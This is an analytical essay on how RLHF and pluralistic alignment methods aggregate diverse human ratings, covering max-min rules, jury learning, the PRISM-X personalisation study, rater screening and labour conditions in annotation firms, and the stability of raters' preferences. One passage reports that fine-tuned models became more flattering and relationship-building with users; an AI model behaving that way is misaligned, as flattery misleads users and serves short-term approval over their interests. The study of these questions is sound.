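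A high loss means that the model predicts a group's choices badly. This could happen because the group is poorly served or because its members disagree with one another, so a high loss doesn't by itself show that the group is disadvantaged. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too cautious and may lower average performance. They suggest a setting that balances worst-group performance against average performance, but leave open how to choose it. *MPO* (2025) describes the max-min rule and a weighted sum of several rewards as two common approaches to diverse preferences, and reports that both have notable practical limitations.

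### The same people under five rules

An invented example shows how much the rule can affect the result. Suppose a chatbot can quote a song lyric in full (output 1) or with the slur masked (output 2). Group A, which makes up 70% of users, values output 1 at 1.0 and output 2 at 0.4. Group B, the other 30%, values output 1 at 0 and output 2 at 0.8.

| Rule | Score of output 1 | Score of output 2 | Choice |
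|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 0.70 | 0.52 | Output 1 |
| Average, with A and B counting equally | 0.50 | 0.60 | Output 2 |
| Max-min between A and B | 0 | 0.40 | Output 2 |
| Max-min between men and women | 0.70 | 0.52 | Output 1 |
| Max-min between A and B, with 0.5 added to B's values | 0.50 | 0.40 | Output 1 |

Averaging over all users gives output 1 a score of $0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.70$ and output 2 a score of $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$. The max-min rule uses the same ratings but compares only the lowest value for each output. That value is 0 for output 1 (from B) and 0.4 for output 2 (from A), so the rule selects output 2.

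In the fourth row, the developer keeps the max-min rule but groups people by gender. If A and B are each half men and half women, then men and women both value output 1 at 0.70 and output 2 at 0.52 on average, so output 1 wins again. A developer could easily make this mistake in good faith. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits are poor predictors of what an individual will think of a reply, so a demographic category may well contain both sides of a dispute. Sorting raters by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the developer still chooses how many groups to look for, and with only one group the max-min rule is the same as averaging all raters.

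The last row is possible because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so no number of comparisons could show whether B's values should be 0.5 higher. But adding 0.5 makes B look better off, and the max-min rule then selects output 1. A developer that uses this rule on rewards learned from comparisons has to choose a zero point for each group, which amounts to deciding how badly off each group is.

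A developer that wants to protect minorities may have collected the wrong data to do so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that when each rater supplies only one comparison, a population of indifferent people can look the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. An egalitarian rule would treat the two populations differently. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell them apart, provided the developer records which two came from the same person.

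The max-min rule also has a drawback that the example doesn't show. If B were only 1% of users, the rule would still select output 2, and the average value would fall from 0.99 to 0.40. Few people would accept that in every dispute, particularly if the small group's preference was to see others insulted. Counting the groups equally has a similar problem, because each member of B would get 99 times the weight of a member of A.

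Other rules preserve disagreement without protecting anyone in particular. One is the maximal lottery, a mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average. Suppose most raters prefer output 1 to output 2, most prefer output 2 to output 3, and most prefer output 3 to output 1. A single reward score cannot represent this cycle, but the lottery can reflect it by spreading its probability over all three outputs. If there are only two outputs and 70% of raters prefer output 1, however, the lottery always produces output 1.

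### Choosing a jury

Some methods model individual raters. The best-known early method is jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed for software that classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. They began with 107,620 social media comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time.

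Gordon and colleagues' model works much like a system that recommends films. It combines representations of the comment, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to, and predicts how that annotator would rate a comment she hasn't seen. The practitioner building the classifier then specifies a jury, for example 12 seats with six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

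In an evaluation, 18 moderators of online communities each composed a jury. Compared with the people in a large toxicity dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. On a five-point scale, the model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone.

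Gordon and colleagues openly leave the choice of jury to the practitioner, who they say is responsible for deciding explicitly whose voices a classifier should reflect. This improves on a majority vote that nobody deliberately chose. A moderator can see which jurors dissented, and the software can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. That feature shows how much a decision depends on who sits on the jury, but it would also help someone find a jury that agrees with her.

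In jury learning, software uses an annotator's past ratings of comments to predict what she would think of others. Unlike a real juror, she doesn't hear a case, argue with the other jurors or cast a vote. She doesn't know that she is on a jury or what it is deciding, and she can't refuse to serve. Someone who has read her ratings can move her from one jury to another, and her predicted vote moves with her. The annotators supply the ratings, and a practitioner uses them to assemble a jury of her choice. The annotators' role counts as consultation under the critics' definition and as evidence under Coyne's.

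Another approach infers a hidden variable, $z$, for each user, without needing named groups or a record of who the user is. In Poddar and colleagues' *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), the reward for an answer becomes $r_\theta(x, y, z)$, so the same answer can earn a high reward for one person and a low one for another. Nobody has to decide how to divide users into groups. But $z$ is a set of unlabelled numbers, so a community would have trouble finding out whether the system had captured its objection.

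### What personal tailoring added in PRISM-X

Giving users different answers may seem to remove the disagreement over the song. Members of A get the full lyric, worth 1.0 to them, and members of B get the masked one, worth 0.8. Both values are higher than the average value of either fixed choice. How much people want this tailoring is an empirical question, and most research on it has used simulated users.

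In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the people who had supplied the data. PRISM collected its ratings in 2023. Two years later, 530 of its 1,500 participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The models all used the same eight-billion-parameter model, except for some of the prompted versions.

The base model had no further training. The pooled model had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings together. The personalised model had learned from the same ratings, with an extra component for each participant, a short string of learned numbers that the model read before her question. Its training loss was

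$$\alpha L_{\text{user}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{generic}}$$

where $L_{\text{user}}$ is the loss when the model reads the participant's own string, $L_{\text{generic}}$ is the loss when it reads one shared by everybody, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The fourth model instead read a description of the participant in ordinary words, based either on her demographics or on a summary of her past conversations and ratings.

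| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Described in words | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Learning from PRISM's ratings clearly helped, but learning each person's own preferences added only about 1.5 points out of 100. The difference between the pooled and personalised models was borderline statistically significant for first replies and not significant when participants ranked the models after longer conversations. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on a diverse population with conflicting preferences might make the model worse for each individual. They found no sign of this and suggest that most users share many preferences.

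That weakens the case against averaging, at least for everyday conversation. It does not settle the question for contested answers, because participants rated replies to their own questions on topics they had chosen. A person may be happy with a model that answers her own questions well even if it gives other people unfair answers about her community. The pooled model's answers may also have been indirectly tailored, since people who ask similar questions often want similar replies, and returning participants may have raised the same topics as in 2023.

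Descriptions based on demographics did worst, with an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the personalised model. Shorter replies explain much of why describing users in words led to lower ratings, and Kirk and colleagues note that larger commercial models would probably use such descriptions better. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that age and gender are a poor guide to what a person wants.

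Training on the ratings also gave the models some bad habits. Both fine-tuned models were more flattering than the others and did more to build a relationship with users. Participants favored these traits even after the researchers controlled for reply length. Kirk and colleagues warn that what people favor in a short test may not be good for them over months or years. Training a model to match its raters' preferences faithfully can therefore make it worse in ways they might regret.

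Personalisation also does not remove a disagreement when an answer affects someone other than the user. A member of A who asks for the lyric may be content to see the slur, but the people it refers to may object to a company producing it for anyone. The developer must then decide whether their objection counts, and a reward model fitted to each user's taste does not take it into account.

### How technical choices compare with the choice of raters

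Kirk and colleagues varied how a model used ratings from a fixed set of people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), varied both the raters and the methods. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge replies to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Most replies had several raters, who gave different scores about 85% of the time.

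On average, men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But agreement within groups was also low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for the six groups used in training.

The researchers then trained seven open models on different versions of the ratings. To see what difference the raters made, they trained one set of models on women's ratings and another on men's, with equal amounts of data. They also changed the rating scale, the way of combining disagreements and the training algorithm. These were the differences in the toxicity of the models' replies:

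| What the researchers compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale or a yes-or-no scale | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating or taking the majority's | 0.084 |
| Two training algorithms, with emotional awareness as a second aim | 0.139 |

In each of the first three rows, the option named first led to less toxic replies. In the last row, direct preference optimization did better than a form of reinforcement learning. Changing how the ratings were combined had more than twice the effect of replacing all the women with men. A developer that recruits raters carefully and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose more than it gained by recruiting, and the raters would have no way to notice.

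Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while averaging the ratings of each reply reduced it by 0.229, which was statistically about as good. They conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but an average reflects how strongly people felt overall without showing who dissented. The benefit therefore seems to come more from avoiding the crude majority label than from preserving anyone's distinct view. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed worked worst, reducing toxicity by 0.039, but this discarded most of the data, which alone could explain the result.

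GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored toxicity in all these tests. It was a reasonable instrument, since it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard to everybody. Its scores can show that a model became less toxic by that standard, but not that the women or the Black participants got the behavior they had asked for.

### If a simulation can replace the rater

The max-min tests used GPT-4 to simulate raters, and jury learning predicts how absent jurors would vote. Synthetic comparisons also cost a small fraction of the price of human ones. If simulated raters are good enough, a developer could get all the opinions of a diverse pool of people without recruiting them.

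Kirk and colleagues checked how close this is by having GPT-4o play each participant. It received the participant's demographics, description of their values and statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, it ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In another, it held the conversations itself.

Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the human participants, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. These correlations are less impressive than they look because they cover only four models, and one version of the simulation put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one. The simulation was much worse at predicting individual preferences. It identified a participant's favorite model 40% of the time when it had read her conversations and 32% of the time when it had held its own conversations, compared with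 25% for guessing. People's own rankings matched the favorites implied by their ratings 69% of the time, which is a fair measure of how accurate any prediction could be.

Simulated participants also favoured models listed first, which real participants did not. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one best 7% of the time, though the order was random. They resembled each other far more than real people did. They also seldom raised abortion, immigration to the United Kingdom or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, which real participants brought up. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training that discourages the model from starting such topics. A developer that relied on these simulations might conclude that the public has little interest in these topics, when their absence partly reflects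 the AI industry's earlier decisions about what models should avoid.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say that better simulation methods already exist, so a case for human raters shouldn't rest on one simulator's errors.

Suppose a later simulator predicts every rater perfectly. If ratings are evidence about what people think, a developer who replaces the raters with the simulator loses only a way to check that it is still right. People's views do change, though perhaps slowly. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% said the statements still reflected their preferences, although almost half edited them when invited to.

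If raters have a share in the decision, however, replacing them with a simulation takes something from them even when every prediction is correct. A government that could forecast an election perfectly would still wrong its citizens by cancelling the vote, because they would lose the power to surprise it and the right to have the result depend on what they actually did. A developer can therefore ask what its raters would lose if it replaced them with an accurate simulation. Raters who only supply evidence would lose income, which matters, but no power over the model. The methods in this section treat ratings as evidence by this test, since all of them work equally well on a good simulation.

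Participants in *PRISM-X* cared how a system learns about them. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as ratings and stated preferences, at 74 on average. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. This is a reason to keep asking people for their preferences even when a system could guess them, but it doesn't show that people want to make the decisions themselves.

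### Protecting a minority without consulting it

A supporter of these methods could reply that it matters little who chose a rule, so long as it protects people. Under the max-min rule, B's members get an answer they value at 0.8 instead of one they value at 0. Laws against discrimination protect many people who had no part in writing them, and people don't generally value the protection less for that reason.

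Participation might even have made B worse off. If all users in the example voted on which rule to adopt, the 70% in A would gain by choosing the average, which gives them the full lyric. A developer that imposed the max-min rule would protect B from the result of a fair vote. Critics who want raters to share in decisions usually answer that a good procedure limits what a majority can do to a minority, but they thereby concede that some protections should not depend on how the raters vote.

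The defence succeeds as an argument for using the methods, but it does not justify calling them participatory, because B is protected in the example without having done anything. B's protection also depends on the developer's continued goodwill. A person who suffers discrimination can go to court, but B has no claim against a developer that regroups its users by gender, shifts the zero point of B's rewards or returns to the average next year. The table of five rules shows that B would lose the masked lyric under any of these changes, and that only the return to the average would look like a change of rule from outside.

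Conitzer and colleagues' *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes that developers make such choices deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. The paper applies the theory to three questions that developers often settle by habit: who should give input, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it.

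For the song, this would mean publishing the groups, their weights, how the developer compared their losses and why it chose one rule over another. Someone in group B could then see that her preference lost because of averaging, and argue for a different rule. She can't do that when the rule is hidden in a loss function. The developer would also find it harder to say that its raters had decided, since a different rule would have produced the opposite answer from the same ratings.

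The Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, and the max-min rule favors whoever is worst off. Social choice theory can identify what each rule favors, but it cannot settle which matters more in a particular dispute. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets even a short list of reasonable conditions, so every rule gives up something that some people will want. An expert can explain the options but has no special claim to choose among them for everyone else.

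Gordon and colleagues imagine how others might share in that choice. In their fictional scenario, Saanvi runs a news-sharing site and finds that her toxicity classifier often disagrees with her users. She composes a better jury, then invites community members to try out different juries and agree on one. They decide to give four seats to the group that a news story concerns. The scenario uses the same software as the real test with 18 moderators, but here the people affected by the classifier's decisions choose whose judgment it should follow. The annotators whose predicted votes fill the seats still take no part in the discussion.

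## Whether paid raters can give their own considered view

A pluralistic reward model can preserve a minority's view only if the minority's ratings express it. Jury learning, for example, predicts what absent annotators would think from their past ratings, on the assumption that those ratings recorded what they thought at the time. But a rater who depends on a client for work may give the answer she expects the client to want. She may also have no opinion and pick an answer because the screen requires one.

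These doubts matter most to people who defend rating as a modest form of participation. They think being heard counts as participation, so their defense depends on the ratings reflecting what raters think. The critics' objection, that raters don't share in decisions, would apply even if the ratings did reflect raters' views.

### Guessing what the client wants

When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, as in one of the roles Coyne describes, their job is to guess the designers' answer. The problem arises when a developer runs the same checks on raters but describes their answers as the raters' own opinions.

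When a developer checks raters against its own reference, or "gold", answers, the raters cannot tell which items are being checked, so their safest course is to answer every item as the developer's staff would. Scoring raters by their agreement with one another has a similar effect. Suppose 30% of raters find a lyric offensive, and one of them knows she is in the minority. If everyone else answers honestly, she will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time if she answers honestly too, and 70% of the time if she calls the lyric harmless. On some platforms, clients can also refuse to pay for work they reject.

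*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening raters. It explains that researchers use the second to keep only raters who agree closely with the experts. In an early example from 2022, OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement when choosing raters for InstructGPT. Its researchers also scored candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cut-off of six out of seven, and made the final choice subjectively, so a candidate who fell below 75% agreement was likely, but not certain, to be rejected.

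A score like this cannot separate dissent from carelessness. Imagine two candidates who answer yes or no to whether each text is sensitive. One reads everything carefully. She agrees with the researchers on 95% of the easy items, which make up 70% of the test, but on only 20% of the rest, because her community draws the line elsewhere. The other reads half of the items, agrees with the researchers on 95% of those, and guesses at random on the remainder. Both score 72.5%:

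$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$$

The researchers themselves might not have passed comfortably. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier summarization project in which researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the task was different.

The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were partly aligning the model to their own preferences. They added that the raters' preferences depended on who gave the instructions and on being paid for the work. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) goes further, remarking that the raters' labour also needed "reinforcing" and that OpenAI's description of training its raters could have been about the language model.

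Still, there is little evidence that the screening distorted InstructGPT's ratings. OpenAI also hired raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%). But few of the prompts could have exposed a conflict of values. In the reward model's training data, only about 1% of prompts asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinionated content. The two groups could easily agree about which summary is clearer but disagree about slurs.

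The raters also had some room for their own taste. In the final evaluation, they were instructed to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The nineteen raters who replied to an anonymous survey generally said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair. The survey is better evidence of how they were treated than of their independence, because people can be content in a job and still give the answers their employer wants.

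### Inside annotation firms

InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, but many annotators work for a firm that stands between them and the client. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at two such firms and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and engineers. The firm in Buenos Aires employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. It paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left them far below the poverty line. The firm in Sofia relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture. Most of those interviewed there were satisfied with the rates, but many wanted steadier work.

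In one project in Sofia, annotators outlined the damage on photographs of cars and graded its severity. The client supplied the categories, the software and a step-by-step guide. The man who briefed the other annotators did not know what the labels were for and had not asked. When annotators labelled pictures inconsistently, he called them into the office to work through examples. The firm's founder valued these "alignment meetings" because they standardised how everyone understood the pictures.

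A project in Buenos Aires gave the annotators more freedom. They had to count vehicles entering a petrol station and choose the categories themselves. They debated whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several worried that they did not know exactly what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity", one reviewer said. The client was trying out several firms before awarding a contract, so this team had an unusually strong reason to please it. Even so, the case suggests that workers who are invited to use their own judgment can still end up trying to guess what the client wants.

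Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who managed annotation projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners who used labelled data. All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, and many hoped the job would lead to a career in AI. They usually worked eight to ten hours a day on contracts averaging 12 to 18 months. When they met a daily target, their employers raised it. Some firms skipped project training so they could impress clients with their speed, and new annotators learned by sitting next to a colleague. Under these conditions, an annotator who stops to think about a hard case falls behind.

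Both studies conclude that the interests and priorities of people higher up largely determine how annotators label data. The chain of command can be long. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes two Indian annotation centres whose parent company won contracts from its head office in Bangalore and passed them on to smaller towns. Some projects produced more than 50,000 annotations a day, and senior annotators checked the work of entry-level staff. A junior annotator who disagreed with a category was therefore several steps away from whoever had chosen it.

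Miceli et al. and Wang et al. mostly studied people who labelled images, before rating chatbots became a large business. A client also has more right to decide what counts as a scratch on a car than to decide what counts as offensive for everyone. These findings show how dependence on a client works, but not how much it changes ratings of language models. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some raters expect the client to check their opinions against its own and others know that it won't.

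Academic projects reduce this pressure by asking raters for their own opinions. PRISM paid participants by the hour to give theirs, so there was no reference answer to guess. DICES also had raters judge for themselves, although it later removed some raters for poor work. Raters may still worry that researchers will reject their work, but imitating the researchers' taste would do little to prevent that.

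### Whether there is a preference to report

Raters who are free to give their own opinion may not have one. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have an opinion before considering how to combine their ratings. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to be answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot, and that it can depend on the wording of the question.

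Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from no signal to a strong signal, and recommend a different treatment for each kind. The last column of the table shows how they classified 44 pairs of ratings from PRISM. In each pair, one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of rating | What it reflects | Recommended treatment | Pairs in PRISM |
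|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | Leave out or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view built from whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | Train on it and preserve differences | 1 |

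They propose telling these apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing a person's answers to related questions. They accept that an unstable preference can still be real. Someone who would pick the first of two answers 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, which a reward model can represent. They are concerned about choices that depend on the wording or the order of the answers, or on nothing at all.

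In the clearest example from PRISM, a person typed "Hello", received a polite greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The average, 53, suggests a lukewarm opinion that the person probably never held. In another case, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.

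The PRISM results are not enough to support the argument about contested values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, or plain factual questions. Only four of the 44 pairs dealt with moral or political matters, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. But they used the type of content to help classify each pair, which partly explains this pattern. The 44 pairs also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

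A broader count from PRISM is less reliable. The researchers first found 136 pairs in which the same person scored answers to similar prompts at least 15 points apart. The prompts were identical in 135 of these pairs, but the chatbot's answers were also identical in only 65. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant to safety because it contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests were. The researchers chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 71% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to the paired request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

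Some of the other gaps may have been reasonable. In one of the "equivalent" pairs, a security researcher wants to find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while a student of security testing asks for detailed steps without giving that assurance. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests about self-injury, they treated a stated safety purpose as a reason to expect a lower harm score. A rater who applied the same principle to the app requests would score them differently and so look inconsistent. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

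### What a filter would remove

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. For this analysis, the researchers did not ask anyone the same question twice. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person $a$ and theme $t$

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

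The ratio divides how widely a person's scores vary within a theme by how widely they vary, on average, in equally large random samples of that person's ratings. When the ratio is near 1, knowing the theme does little to help predict how the person will score a request. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Varied scores within a theme could also be a sign of close reading. Suppose two people rate ten requests about weapons, from museum history to bomb-making, and ten about cooking. A strict rater gives 100 to every weapons request and 0 to every cooking request. A permissive rater gives 100 to the five most dangerous weapons requests and 0 to everything else. Both would give the same scores if asked again. Yet the strict rater's ratio on the weapons theme is 0 and the permissive rater's is about 1.4, so the filter would keep the strict rater and remove the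 permissive one.

The raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues call inconsistent were also more permissive, with average harm scores 13 points lower than those of the consistent half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But the weapons example shows that a settled difference of opinion could produce the same pattern, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

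According to the abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much. The researchers also repeatedly drew panels of five people and took each panel's majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so 17 reversals would be about 11%. The headline figure of 18.6% is close to the two counts added together, or 28 of 150. The paper has no figure for a random half of the raters, which would also reverse some close verdicts.

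Even a change on one request in nine would matter for a safety filter, and the people a developer removes would have no way to object. They would not belong mainly to one demographic group, since the researchers tested age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and political views, among other traits, and found that none predicted inconsistency well. A developer who checked the pool's demographics would therefore find nothing wrong, even after removing much of one side of an argument about what chatbots may discuss.

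Asking raters the same question twice is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If a rater's answers conflict, the developer can show her both and ask which she stands by. If the developer deletes the answers instead, it treats her as having had nothing to say. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

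Repetition is also limited because it measures how stable an answer is, not whose opinion it expresses. A rater who has memorized the client's standard would pass all of these consistency tests. A developer that combined the tests with a strict agreement score could end up with very stable ratings that reflect little besides the developer's own view.

### Paid jurors and assembly members

Pay alone doesn't prevent people from giving their own considered view. Courts commonly pay jurors, and organisers often pay members of citizens' assemblies, which are groups of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question and recommend what to do. Few people think that payment makes the jurors' verdict or the members' recommendation any less their own.

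Instructions and screening do not settle whether raters can give their own considered view either, since judges also instruct jurors on the law and courts turn some candidates away. Screening by opinion causes problems in court too. In American death penalty trials, courts exclude people whose opposition to execution would prevent them from following the law, and critics have long argued that this leaves juries more willing to convict.

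One important difference is that paid raters, unlike jurors, can lose work for disagreeing with whoever pays them. A rater who keeps departing from the reference answers can lose her next contract, while a juror receives the same fee whether she convicts or acquits. Jurors gained protection from punishment after a London court fined a jury in 1670 for acquitting two Quaker preachers, William Penn and William Mead. One of the jurors, Edward Bushel, refused to pay and went to prison, and a higher court then ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts.

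| | Contract annotation | Academic opinion study | Jury | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose standard people apply | Usually the client's | Their own | The law, as the judge explains it | Their own, on a set question |
| Whether disagreement can cost them work or pay | Yes | Not normally | No | Not normally |
| What they learn first | The client's guidelines | Often only the item itself | Evidence and arguments from both sides | Briefings and expert testimony |
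| Discussion with others | Sometimes, to make labels uniform | Rarely | Before the verdict | Over several sessions |

Time also limits how carefully raters can consider their answers. DIVE's raters judged about 50 images in 37 minutes, or roughly 45 seconds each. That is long enough for a sincere reaction, which may be all a developer needs to learn what upsets people at first sight. But such a reaction is poor evidence of what raters would think after hearing from someone who disagreed.

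Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that unsettled views may become firmer with deliberation. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees saw participants' priorities change after a series of comparisons. Some broad views seem fairly settled already, since most returning participants in *PRISM-X* still endorsed their earlier statements. But people can easily agree with their own words when they reread them, and they can still hold a general principle while being unsure how it applies to a particular song.

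Discussion can also make people less independent, which was the purpose of the alignment meetings in Sofia. It helps people reach their own view only if they can still disagree when it ends. Juries and assemblies can allow this, since a jury that cannot agree can end without a verdict and an assembly can publish a minority view.

Paid raters could work under better conditions without becoming a jury. A developer could pay them for their time regardless of their opinions, and check their attention with separate factual questions. It could tell them what the ratings are for, and let them explain their answers or revise them later. It could also let them say they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of survey answers shifts dramatically when researchers add a "don't know" option. OpenAI already encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark two answers as tied when they seemed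 about equally good.

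## Who decides what raters are asked

A rater who is free to disagree and has plenty of time to think may still have no chance to mention what matters most to her, because someone else wrote the question. Agenda-setting power is control over the questions, the available answers and the matters open to decision. InstructGPT's raters had very little of it, as did the mothers in the playground surveys that Arnstein distrusted.

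### What people asked for in their own words

PRISM's creators did ask one open question. Before the rating began, they asked each of the 1,500 participants to imagine instructing an AI model and describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the replies, which averaged 40 words, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

One researcher read every reply and labelled 400 of them without preset categories to find common themes. The two researchers then tried to have a language model build the list of categories, but these became too broad or repetitive as the model read more replies. They instead adapted an existing list of human values, and the first researcher coded each value mentioned in a reply as wanted, mixed or rejected. A language model separately coded all the replies, and a second person coded a 10% sample.

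The two coders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each coder applied a label to half of the replies, that score would mean they agreed about 75% of the time. The first coder had also seen the language model's labels before doing her own full coding. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the agreement moderate, so a gap of a few points between two values means little.

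| What the participant mentioned | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and helpfulness | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety rules and refusals | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, or bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

About half of the participants (49%) asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But people meant different things by truth. Most simply asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds, while others wanted expert consensus or claims with reliable sources. Others wanted the model to state unpopular views and reject political correctness. A model that always followed expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

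Participants also often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not count the people who made this distinction. The closest category, customisation, covers 12% of participants, but it also includes people who wanted a model to learn their personal tastes. It is also one of the categories on which the two coders disagreed most. PRISM's creators had invited such answers by asking participants to specify any differences between contexts.

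The replies show what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. But the replies were more than passing thoughts, since most participants who returned for *PRISM-X* two years later still endorsed what they had written.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a comparison of two answers does not record why the rater chose one or how strongly she preferred it. It also does not separate her own taste from her view of what would be good for everyone, and she cannot bring up anything that neither answer raises.

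A developer can fix the first two problems with a better form, by asking the rater for her reasons and offering a scale instead of two buttons. The developer could also ask separately what she wants for herself and what she thinks other people should get. The last problem is harder to fix because the developer has to know what to ask about.

Suppose a rater wants the chatbot to mask a slur in a song lyric unless the user asks for the exact words. She prefers the masked version when a user asks what the song is about and the full one when a user asks for an exact quotation. A single comparison cannot express her rule, but these two together can, because a reward model's input includes the prompt as well as the answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale are therefore too pessimistic when they suggest that comparisons cannot capture distinctions between default and on-request behaviour at all. But the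 developer must think to show her both prompts. If her rule also depends on whether the user is an adult and whether the setting is fictional, the developer has eight situations to cover, even though she could state the rule in one sentence.

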